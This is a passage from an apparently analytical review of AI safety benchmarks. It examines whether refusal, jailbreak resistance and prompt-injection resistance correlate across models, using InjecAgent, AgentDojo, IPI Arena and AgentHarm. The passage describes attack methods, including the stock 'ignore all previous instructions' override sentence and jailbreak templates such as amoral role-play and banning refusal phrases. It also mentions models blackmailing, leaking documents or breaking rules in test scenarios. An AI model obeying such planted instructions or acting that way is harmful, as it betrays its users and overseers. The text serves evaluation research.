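Of 30 agents, Llama2-13B is the safest when successful attacks are measured as a share of all outputs (the last column), but the fifth least safe when they are measured as a share of usable outputs (the column before it). The rank correlation between the two columns across all the agents is only 0.67 (computed for this report), although both describe the same outputs and use the same definition of a successful attack. Zhan and colleagues prefer the share of usable outputs and limit their main analysis to agents with more than half their outputs usable. This limit is sensible because Llama2-13B's 50% is based on about 18 outputs.

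The problem also arises when the attacker gets several tries. In *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attacker revises its text after each failure. An attempt that ends in a technical error or an unreadable output uses up a try without giving the attacker useful feedback. A model that often produces such outputs will therefore seem slightly harder to attack.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

InjecAgent uses fixed attack text. In its "enhanced" setting, the same sentence precedes every planted instruction and tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions. Among the 20 agents with mostly usable outputs, the rank correlation between the basic and enhanced settings is 0.80 (also computed here). That is fairly high, but the added sentence raised Mistral-7B's attack success rate from 16.7% to 53.5%, which moved it from sixth safest to fifteenth. Claude 2's rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4%. Zhan and colleagues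 suggest that the stock phrase made the attack easier for the model to detect.

An attack's success can depend even on the name it uses for the model. A generic version of AgentDojo's main attack succeeded against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time, but only 23.7% of the time when the text addressed the model as Claude. If researchers reuse an attack written for one model without changing it, other models could look safer than they are. Choosing the most effective of four wordings for each case raised success by a further 10%. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore designed AgentDojo so that researchers can add attacks adapted to each model or defence.

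Work on injection detectors shows how much the attack text can differ between benchmarks. A detector is a separate program that scans incoming text, so its score doesn't measure a model's own resistance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared 15 detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text. PIGuard ranked first on the BIPIA benchmark, where it caught 95.1% of injections, and thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it caught 2.1%. Across all 15 detectors, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.01. A detector can learn the style of one benchmark's attacks without learning to recognise injections in general, and a language model trained on similar examples might do the same.

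### Two public competitions

Human attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. In the larger of two public competitions, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, but the mix of scenarios and goals differed, so the gap doesn't establish that the models were worse at resisting injections. The main ranking of models pools direct and indirect attacks, so it is not a ranking of injection resistance. When the organisers replayed selected successful attacks on 19 models, one attempt per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models, so it barely distinguishes them.

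The second competition supplied the attacks for IPI Arena and tested only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and the ranking of the models stayed largely stable throughout. However, participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

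Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, unchanged, on every model that could process them. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer the least resistant, since Alibaba's Qwen3 VL was at 53% and Amazon's Nova Premier at 51%. The most resistant model was therefore the same under adaptive and fixed attacks, but the least resistant model changed. The reruns were biased because more of the attacks had originally succeeded against the less resistant models.

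In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. The same asymmetry appeared in the 2025 competition. A single trait would produce this pattern, because an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model should beat the others too. This is some of the best evidence that injection resistance is at least partly one trait. But participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would exaggerate how well attacks transfer. In 2025, models from the same developer also shared particular weaknesses, which a single trait does not explain.

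Results agreed well but not perfectly across tools, code and screens. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen and 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary tools, and it would have ranked worst even without the screen scenarios. However, the most effective attack strategies mostly differed between the three settings.

### The same models on two benchmarks

The direct way to test whether injection benchmarks agree is to run many models on two of them and correlate the scores. No published correlation of this kind has an adequate sample. Li and colleagues came closest, running 12 models on AgentDojo and on 50 InjecAgent cases. Ten models had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, and another failed only one case. The rank correlation (τ) computed from their rounded scores is about −0.25, but it depends entirely on the two models with nonzero InjecAgent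 rates and is no evidence that the benchmarks disagree.

Agreement was much better within AgentDojo, where rankings from the four main environments had τ values between 0.76 and 0.92. Models that follow injected instructions in banking tasks also tend to follow them in travel-booking tasks, at least when the benchmark's design and scoring stay the same. Refusal tests likewise agreed well across topics within a single format.

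Li and colleagues' AgentDojo scores may be reversed and need checking before anyone correlates them with other results. Li and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Opus 4.5 had been the hardest model to attack in the 2026 competition. They attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones. However, they calculate attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score, and AgentDojo's security function checks whether the attacker's goal *has* been met, so subtracting its result from one would make the safest models look the most vulnerable. Reversing the scores would change the τ with InjecAgent from −0.25 to +0.25 but leave the agreement between environments unchanged.

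## Do models that refuse harmful tasks also resist injection?

A model that refuses to help its own user commit fraud may still obey a stranger's email that tells it to do something wrong. Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they tested the same models for both refusal and injection resistance. In their data, models that scored as safe on harmful agent tasks also tended to resist jailbreaks in chat, but they were no better than other models at resisting injection.

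### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from nine developers, including six models from OpenAI and three each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. They ran each model once on each of these tests:

| Test | The model's task | What raises the safety score | Models scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carry out a harmful multi-step task that the user states openly | Meeting fewer of the task's grading criteria | 19 |
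| StrongREJECT prompts with jailbreaks | Answer a forbidden request wrapped in a jailbreak template | Giving less harmful help | 22 |
| InjecAgent | Respond to tool output that contains a planted instruction | Following fewer planted instructions | 22 |
| R-Judge | Label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe | Labelling harmless records correctly | 21 |
| AgentDojo, workplace chat only | Finish the user's task despite planted instructions | Following fewer planted instructions | 5 |

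AgentHarm tests direct refusal in an agent setting, and the StrongREJECT prompts test jailbreak resistance in chat. The jailbreak test used 50 prompts and three published templates. One template tells the model to play an amoral character, one forbids the usual refusal phrases, and one tells the model to open its answer with words of agreement. Under the role-play template alone, 11 of the 22 models refused every request, so the test could not distinguish between them. Averaging over all three templates removed this ceiling effect.

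More capable models might do better on several tests for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, so Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge. They gave the models 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and averaged the two standardised results. They then ranked the models on knowledge and on each of the two scores they wanted to compare. From a model's knowledge rank they predicted its rank on each score, and they correlated the leftover differences. The result is a partial correlation. It tells us whether models that are unusually safe *for their level of knowledge* on one test are also unusually safe on the other. For ordinary correlations, the same idea gives

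r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

where x and y are the two scores and c is knowledge.

### What each score predicts

Wang and colleagues compared three of the benchmarks with jailbreak resistance and with two other outcomes. One was whether a model avoided blackmail and leaking documents in fictional workplace scenarios. The other was its success at ordinary customer-service tasks for a shop. These are the partial correlations:

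| Benchmark | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Completing ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | +0.72 (+0.17 to +0.97) | +0.13 (−0.39 to +0.59) | −0.23 (−0.79 to +0.23) |
| InjecAgent | +0.21 (−0.36 to +0.67) | +0.28 (−0.30 to +0.57) | +0.16 (−0.28 to +0.62) |
| R-Judge | −0.11 (−0.73 to +0.56) | +0.37 (−0.16 to +0.74) | −0.09 (−0.62 to +0.41) |

Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models. Wang and colleagues recomputed it for every possible way of drawing the developers with replacement, and the ranges in brackets cover the middle 95% of the results. They resampled developers because models from the same company tend to be similar, and treating them as independent would make the ranges too narrow.

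Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is clearly different from zero. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the models' adjusted jailbreak scores at random, a correlation this strong appeared about once in 2,000 shuffles. The actual correlation was also positive under each jailbreak template, at +0.44 for the role-play, +0.70 for the ban on refusal phrases and +0.62 for the agreeable opening.

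AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, so incompetence could have inflated its correlation with jailbreak resistance. Wang and colleagues therefore had a Gemini model count how often each model refused the AgentHarm tasks. Using this refusal rate instead of the safety score lowered the correlation only from +0.72 to +0.67. Models that refuse more harmful agent tasks therefore also seem to resist jailbreaks better.

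A habit of refusing everything doesn't seem to explain the link either. Across 17 models, AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation (−0.01) with refusing the harmless questions in XSTest. Refusals of XSTest's harmful questions were less informative because every model refused between 83% and 100% of them, and their partial correlation with AgentHarm safety was only +0.24. Models that refused nearly all harmful questions in chat could still differ widely as agents.

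Missing results add some uncertainty. Qwen-2.5-7B and Cohere's Command-R had no usable AgentHarm score, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of possible scores. The correlation with jailbreak resistance stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90 for safety, the range from resampling developers would have been −0.22 to +0.90.

InjecAgent's correlation of +0.21 with jailbreak resistance is much less certain. Its range runs from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one, so we can't tell from it whether injection resistance and jailbreak resistance are unrelated or share a modest general tendency.

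### The same 18 models on AgentHarm and InjecAgent

For a company choosing an email assistant, the most direct comparison is between refusing the user's harmful tasks and resisting planted instructions. Wang and colleagues list both scores for 18 models, so readers can calculate the rank correlation between them. Rank 1 is the safest, tied models each get the average of their ranks, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

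| Model | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent resistance | AgentHarm rank | InjecAgent rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 1 | 17 | 256 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.81 | 0.77 | 2 | 11 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 0.35 | 3 | 15 | 144 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Nova-Lite | 0.76 | 0.88 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nova-Pro | 0.75 | 0.60 | 6 | 14 | 64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.62 | 0.71 | 7 | 13 | 36 |
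| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.92 | 9.5 | 2 | 56.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 9.5 | 7 | 6.25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.51 | 0.87 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.90 | 12 | 3 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 13 | 1 | 144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.39 | 0.31 | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 | 0.34 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 | 0.89 | 16 | 4 | 144 |
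| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.24 | 0.78 | 17.5 | 10 | 56.25 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 17.5 | 9 | 72.25 |

The last column adds up to 1,199, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 1,199) / (18 × (18² − 1)) = 1 − 7,194 / 5,814 = −0.24

Correcting exactly for the few ties also gives −0.24. If anything, models that did better on AgentHarm did slightly worse on InjecAgent. All six OpenAI models are in the top eight on InjecAgent, but they range from fourth to sixteenth on AgentHarm. Two of Meta's three models are in the top three on AgentHarm, but all three are in the bottom four on InjecAgent.

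Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.33 between AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores across 19 models, one more than their published table includes. The extra model appears to be Qwen3-32B, which they left out of the table because too many of its R-Judge answers were unusable. Its InjecAgent score would put it second, so it must have come near the bottom on AgentHarm to lower the correlation that much.

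A correlation of −0.33 among 19 models is weak evidence of a trade-off. Random rankings would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six. A rough 95% interval, computed here as if the models were independent, runs from −0.7 to +0.15. This range includes zero but is well below the +0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Removing any one developer's models left the correlation negative, between −0.51 and −0.23.

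The −0.33 is a raw correlation, while the correlations with jailbreak resistance are adjusted for knowledge. The adjustment makes little difference here. In the 18-model table, developer-reported GPQA scores have a rank correlation of +0.12 with AgentHarm and +0.29 with InjecAgent. Controlling for GPQA changes the correlation between AgentHarm and InjecAgent from −0.24 to −0.29.

### Noise and unusable outputs

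Noisy tests can hide a real relationship, so it's worth checking how consistent these two are. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's items into random halves, correlated the models' scores on the two halves, and corrected for the halves being shorter than the full test. The resulting reliabilities were 0.98 for InjecAgent and 0.96 for AgentHarm. Spearman's correction then gives

−0.24 / √(0.98 × 0.96) = −0.25

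With tests this consistent, a true correlation of +0.70 would show up as +0.68 on average, so the choice of items can't explain why the two rankings disagree. However, these reliabilities come from a single run of each model, so they don't include variation between runs. They would also be high for a test that consistently measured the wrong thing.

Unusable outputs are a bigger concern. InjecAgent's scorer could interpret all 300 of o3-mini's outputs but only 116 (39%) of Llama-3.1-8B's, and the published score excludes the rest. Llama-3.1-8B's published score is 32% of injections resisted. It would be 74% if every unusable output counted as safe and 12% if every one counted as a successful attack. More knowledgeable models tended to produce more usable outputs, so excluding the unusable ones affects some models more than others.

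Wang and colleagues publish all three versions of the InjecAgent score. The rank correlations of each with AgentHarm, computed here for the same 18 models, are:

| How InjecAgent treats unusable outputs | Rank correlation with AgentHarm |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | −0.24 |
| Counts them as safe | −0.20 |
| Counts them as successful attacks | −0.06 |

The apparent trade-off nearly disappears under the harshest rule, but no version produces a positive correlation. The safest conclusion is that AgentHarm scores were almost useless for predicting how these models ranked on InjecAgent.

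This makes sense, because most of InjecAgent's attacker goals would be unobjectionable coming from the user, so skill at recognising harm helps little.

### Two behaviours or one?

We can apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria by treating AgentHarm and the jailbreak test as two measures of harmful compliance, which means giving harmful help when asked.

| Pair of tests | Same behaviour? | Same setting? | Correlation |
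|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and the jailbreak test | Yes, harmful compliance | No, agent and chat | +0.72 (adjusted) |
| AgentHarm and InjecAgent | No | Yes, both agent | −0.33 (raw) |
| InjecAgent and the jailbreak test | No | No, agent and chat | +0.21 (adjusted) |
| InjecAgent and AgentDojo | Yes, injection resistance | Yes, both agent | Too few models |

Harmful compliance meets the criteria, at least by these estimates. Its two tests agree strongly despite using different tasks and settings, and each agrees less with InjecAgent. The comparison in the second row is especially useful because AgentHarm and InjecAgent disagree even though their shared agent setting should push them towards agreement.

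The scorers could still introduce a method effect, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both used OpenAI models as graders, while InjecAgent used fixed rules. But when Wang and colleagues had a Gemini model regrade the jailbreak responses, its scores correlated at 0.98 with the originals. The link with AgentHarm also held when Gemini counted the refusals, so shared grading is unlikely to account for most of that link.

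The evidence that injection resistance is a separate trait is weaker because it depends on one test, InjecAgent. InjecAgent might disagree with AgentHarm because injection resistance is a separate trait, or because InjecAgent measures something peculiar to its own format. To support the first explanation, the study would need a second injection test that agreed with InjecAgent across many models. AgentDojo could have been that test, but only five models have scores on it. The ranges for +0.72 and +0.21 also overlap, so the difference between the correlations is uncertain.

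Wang and colleagues could have grouped the tests to fit their results. They say they recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure before looking at the correlations, but their notes have no independent timestamps. They also gave neutral descriptions of the tests to seven language models from different developers. All seven classed AgentHarm and the jailbreak test as measures of "harm blocking". Five or six of them, depending on the options offered, classed InjecAgent as a measure of recognising risk. This is only mild support for the grouping, because the researchers who defined the categories had already seen the results.

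If InjecAgent measures risk recognition, its scores should correlate with those on R-Judge, which asks models to spot risks in records of what other agents did. The correlation was small, at +0.30 across 21 models, and fell to +0.03 when Wang and colleagues left out one developer's models. R-Judge scores were essentially uncorrelated with AgentHarm scores (+0.02). A model's ability to recognise risks in other agents' actions is apparently a poor predictor of whether it refuses harmful tasks or resists injections.

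R-Judge's own headline score would have confused matters further. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get

F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Wang and colleagues therefore used specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels as harmless, in most of their comparisons.

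The blackmail results also count against a single safety trait. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of +0.72 with jailbreak resistance but only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. A general safety trait should have raised both correlations. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the range for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero when Wang and colleagues resample developers.

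### What a small sample can hide

Wang and colleagues' results show that a small sample can easily mislead. Across their first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about the same share as would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

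Eighteen models are also too few to count traits with any confidence. Wang and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on five scores: R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, MMLU and GPQA. The first component of the ranked scores explained 40.8% of the variance, an eigenvalue of 2.04. That is below 2.18, the value random data exceeded about 5% of the time, so parallel analysis kept no factors.

The models may still have lasting safety traits, since a sample this small can easily miss real factors. But the first component would have been an odd candidate for a general safety trait anyway. AgentHarm loaded on it with the opposite sign from InjecAgent and R-Judge, so a model with a higher score on it would tend to be better at resisting injections and worse at refusing harmful tasks.

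The models also all date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since trained newer models more heavily against injection. If a developer now works on all the safety behaviours at once, its models' scores on them could rise together, even if those scores were unrelated in Wang and colleagues' sample.

### Twelve newer models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They also used the same models' published scores on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. They concluded that the four benchmarks' safety rankings of the models agreed no better than random rankings would.

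Their main statistic was Kendall's W, which measures how far several rankings agree. Add up each model's ranks across the benchmarks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With m benchmarks, n models and no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W ranges from 0, when every model has the same total, to 1, when all the benchmarks rank the models identically and the totals are as spread out as possible. Unrelated rankings give a W of 1/m on average, or 0.25 for four benchmarks, because chance alone spreads the totals a little.

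Li and colleagues found a W of 0.10 across the 11 models with complete results. Unrelated rankings would give a value at least that high about 94% of the time. Without ties, the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), where m is the number of benchmarks, so a W of 0.10 corresponds to an average of −0.20.

Their published scores don't quite reproduce this figure. The 11 models' rank totals range from 17 for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 34 for Grok 4.20, with an average of 24, and S is 267. The usual correction for the many tied scores reduces the formula's denominator from 21,120 to 16,848, which gives a W of 0.19. Rounding in the published table may explain the difference, and 0.19 is still below the average for unrelated rankings.

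A single W for four benchmarks doesn't show whether refusal predicts injection resistance, because it combines that comparison with five others. The pairwise correlations are more relevant, but InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to them, because Grok 4.20 was the only one of the 11 models to obey a planted instruction, and it obeyed just one. It also had the worst AgentHarm score for harmful task completion, at 0.74, while no other model exceeded 0.20. Kendall's τ between AgentHarm and InjecAgent is +0.45 entirely because Grok 4.20 obeyed that one instruction.

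AgentDojo is therefore the only injection test in this study that separates most of the models. Its published scores have a τ of −0.24 with AgentHarm. However, the AgentDojo scores may be reversed, so the apparent agreement with the slight negative relationship in Wang and colleagues' data may not be real.

### Is the AgentDojo column reversed?

The doubt comes from the 100% attack success rates for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which obeyed any planted instructions on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues calculated these rates as one minus AgentDojo's security score, but the security function in the original benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues records whether the attack succeeded. Invariant Labs, which helped develop the benchmark, also describes security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal.

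The software that Li and colleagues ran could have used the opposite convention. Their setup included an environment called "workspace plus" and left out tasks that need a sandbox, which matches the version of AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, in Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run benchmarks. The Inspect Evals documentation for AgentDojo defines security as whether the agent avoided carrying out the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets. The definition and the bracketed phrase contradict each other on whether a high score is good, so the documentation doesn't settle which convention the software used.

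Other AgentDojo results suggest that the column is reversed. In the original comparison of ten models, the highest attack success rate was 47.69%, for GPT-4o. Eleven of Li and colleagues' 12 models are listed with higher rates. In the Inspect Evals version, the rates were 31.4% for GPT-4o and 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released about a year before the three models listed at 100%. Reversing the column would give attack success rates of 0% for those three models, 3% for GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, and 60% for Grok 4.20.

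Li and colleagues cite the similar rankings across AgentDojo's environments as evidence that the 100% scores are real, but the rankings would be just as similar if every environment's scores were reversed. Llama 4 Maverick's results are better evidence against a reversal. Its attack success rate on InjecAgent was 42%, the highest of the 12 models, but reversing the AgentDojo scores would give it a rate of only 8% on AgentDojo.

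Here is how the results would change. Li and colleagues report the τ for AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, and all the other values are calculated from their published scores.

| Measure of agreement | Column as published | Column reversed |
|---|---|---|
| τ, AgentHarm and AgentDojo | −0.24 | +0.24 |
| τ, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| τ, ODCV-Bench and AgentDojo | −0.53 | +0.53 |
| W, all four benchmarks | 0.19 | 0.56 |

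All three correlations with AgentDojo change sign, and W rises to 0.56, well above the 0.25 expected from unrelated rankings. By a standard approximation, the chance of unrelated rankings producing a W this high is about 1 in 70, though the approximation may be inaccurate with so many ties. The study's main conclusion, that the benchmarks show no agreement, would then no longer hold.

Much of the new agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the 11 models with results on all four benchmarks. The other 10 all score zero on InjecAgent, so removing Grok 4.20 leaves only three benchmarks to compare. With the AgentDojo column reversed, W for those 10 models is 0.48. Unrelated rankings on three benchmarks would average 0.33 and reach 0.48 about one time in six.

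Without Grok 4.20, the τ between AgentHarm (refusal) and AgentDojo (injection resistance) is −0.05 with the column as published and +0.05 with it reversed, so the column's direction hardly matters for this pair. The remaining ten models are also hard to tell apart on AgentHarm, because their unsafe scores run from 0.04 to 0.20 on only 50 tasks and the confidence intervals for the best and worst models overlap. GPT-5.4 also graded the AgentHarm responses, including its own. At most, the data suggest that a very permissive model may be easy to attack in other ways too.

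The reversal seems more likely than not, but only the scoring code or the logs of individual runs could confirm it. Li and colleagues say they have released their experimental results, so other researchers should be able to check. Until someone does, neither the W of 0.10 nor the corrected 0.56 is good evidence about whether safety is one trait.

New data would help more than further analysis of these 12 models. Jaiswal and colleagues tested ten small models, but their "prompt injection" attacks came from the user, so their results can't provide that data. A more promising source is Inspect Evals' *b3*, a benchmark that includes attempts to bypass a model's content policy alongside attacks that steal data or take over its tools. Separate scores for each type of attack, from a few dozen models, would allow a much better comparison of jailbreak and injection resistance. The shared format could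 make the scores correlate more strongly than the traits themselves do, so a low correlation would be more informative than a high one.

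## Could capability or a shared developer explain the correlations?

Two safety scores can correlate because the models differ in something else, such as how capable they are or how much their developers spend on safety. Either difference could make refusal, jailbreak resistance and injection resistance rise together without a single trait behind them, or could hide a trait that does exist.

### How a third variable creates or hides a correlation

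The partial correlation formula from the previous section can show how capability creates a correlation or hides one. Suppose refusal and injection resistance correlate at 0.30, and their correlations with capability are 0.60 and 0.50. The partial correlation is then

(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0

Capability accounts for the whole correlation. Among equally capable models, those that refuse more are no better at resisting injections.

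Now suppose that more capable models refuse more but are easier to hijack, so that injection resistance correlates −0.50 with capability. Refusal and injection resistance are uncorrelated. The formula gives

(0 + 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.43

Here capability was hiding a moderate link, and a study that reported only the raw correlation would have missed it.

The adjustment works only as well as the measure of capability. Suppose researchers in the first example use an exam whose scores correlate 0.80 with true capability. The measured correlations with capability shrink to 0.48 and 0.40, and the partial correlation is 0.13 instead of zero. Adjusting can also remove too much. Recognizing a disguised request for fraud takes skill, so adjusting for capability may remove part of what makes a model resist jailbreaks.

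### Safety scores and capability in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how strongly scores on safety benchmarks are correlated with capability. They ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and standardised the scores on each benchmark. Each model's capability score was the weighted sum of its 12 results, with the weights chosen so that the sum varied as much as possible across models (the first principal component). This component captured 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark scores.

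These are some of the rank correlations they found between capability and safety, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer:

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral questions correctly | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| ANLI | Answering deliberately tricky language questions | +0.82 |
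| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that add an optimised string of text | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting templates that people wrote | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model wrote and refined | −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

A high score on ETHICS therefore mostly reflected general capability, but more capable models were slightly less resistant to jailbreaks. All three jailbreak tests used HarmBench's harmful requests with attacks that were not tailored to each model. A weak model may have scored well because it could not follow an elaborate role-play.

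The negative jailbreak correlations are also uncertain. Even if the 26 models were independent, only the TAP correlation would be clearly different from zero. The models were not independent, because eight were different sizes of one Qwen release.

### What newer studies have found

Later work has mostly found weak links between capability and safety, more often in the other direction. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between knowledge and jailbreak resistance in their original models, and a modest positive one after adding newer models. For injections, Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success in their competition with scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, while *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used MMLU-Pro, another academic exam. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares a different behaviour, agents' propensity for dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity,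 with models' ratings on LMArena, a general measure of chat quality.

In this table, a positive correlation means that more capable models were safer:

| Study | Safety behaviour | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Refusing harmful agent tasks (AgentHarm) | 18 | +0.12 |
| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreak resistance, original models | 21 | +0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | Jailbreak resistance, with newer models | 41 | +0.34 |
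| Wang and colleagues | Injection resistance (InjecAgent) | 18 | +0.29 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Injection resistance (IPI Arena) | 13 | +0.31 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Injection resistance (INFUSE) | 16 | +0.28 |
| *PropensityBench* | Avoiding dangerous actions | – | +0.10 |

All three injection tests show a correlation of about +0.3, but none includes enough models to distinguish that from zero. INFUSE tested 19 models, but its capability plot leaves out three of them, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The rise in the jailbreak correlation from +0.08 to +0.34 could also be due to chance.

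These figures limit how much capability can explain. If capability were the only link between two scores, their correlation would equal the product of their correlations with capability. For jailbreak and injection resistance, that is about 0.34 × 0.30, or 0.10, so a stronger correlation between them would need another explanation. Knowledge also doesn't explain the link between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, which was +0.72 after the adjustment.

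Knowledge exams are an incomplete measure of capability, however, because an agent may know a lot of science and still be poor at using tools. Model size also matters, since the dominant factor in capability benchmarks disappeared when Kearns accounted for it. A factor analysis of safety scores needs to account for model size too before anyone calls its first factor a safety trait.

Capability and safety also appear only weakly linked in the newest models on a different kind of safety test. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights, scores answers separately for capability and for avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score by 0.54 points, but its harm score was barely better than that of Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points worse on harm. The benchmark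 does not test refusal, jailbreak resistance or injection resistance, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

### Recognising an attack and carrying it out

A weak overall correlation can result from two strong effects that cancel out. A more capable model may be better at noticing that an instruction came from a stranger's email, but also better at carrying it out. In the earlier model of injection attacks, the success rate for harmless goals is f × c, the chance of being fooled times the chance of completing the task. Suppose a weak agent has an f of 50% and a c of 30%, and a strong agent has an f of 30% and a c of 90%. Although the strong agent is harder to fool, the attack succeeds against it 27% of the time, compared with 15% for the weak agent.

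Cipher jailbreaks can work the same way, since a weak model may fail to decode them.

INFUSE offers some evidence that competence helps the attacker. It gives agents 40 computing tasks, such as fixing bugs, and plants instructions in the files and other material they read. A language model judges whether the injection influenced the agent's actions, and a program separately checks for concrete results, such as a stolen file. By the judge's count, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

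Across the 18 models with published scores, attack success and success at ordinary tasks have a rank correlation of 0.56 when programs check both, so agents that finish more work for their users also tend to finish more work for attackers. The correlation is only 0.11 when the language model judges both, probably because the programs count an attack only if it leaves a result, while the judge counts any influence on the agent's actions. Competence may matter more for completing an attack than for falling for it. The judge also missed some attacks that people caught, so 0.11 may be too low.

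More capable agents are not always more vulnerable, though. GPT-5.4 completed as many ordinary INFUSE tasks as GPT-5, but attacks against it succeeded only 12.6% of the time as scored by the judge and 19.6% as scored by the program. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the Llama and Gemma families, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than the 14-billion one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so that figure is weak evidence of its resistance.

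In IPI Arena, the more capable Claude 4.5 models were more resistant, although part of the gap came from what the models told users afterwards. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model because the replayed set included attacks that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

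Extra reasoning may help too. The same attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with thinking mode on and 35% with it off. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports only a marginal gain from turning on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and negligible benefit from longer reasoning in o3-mini.

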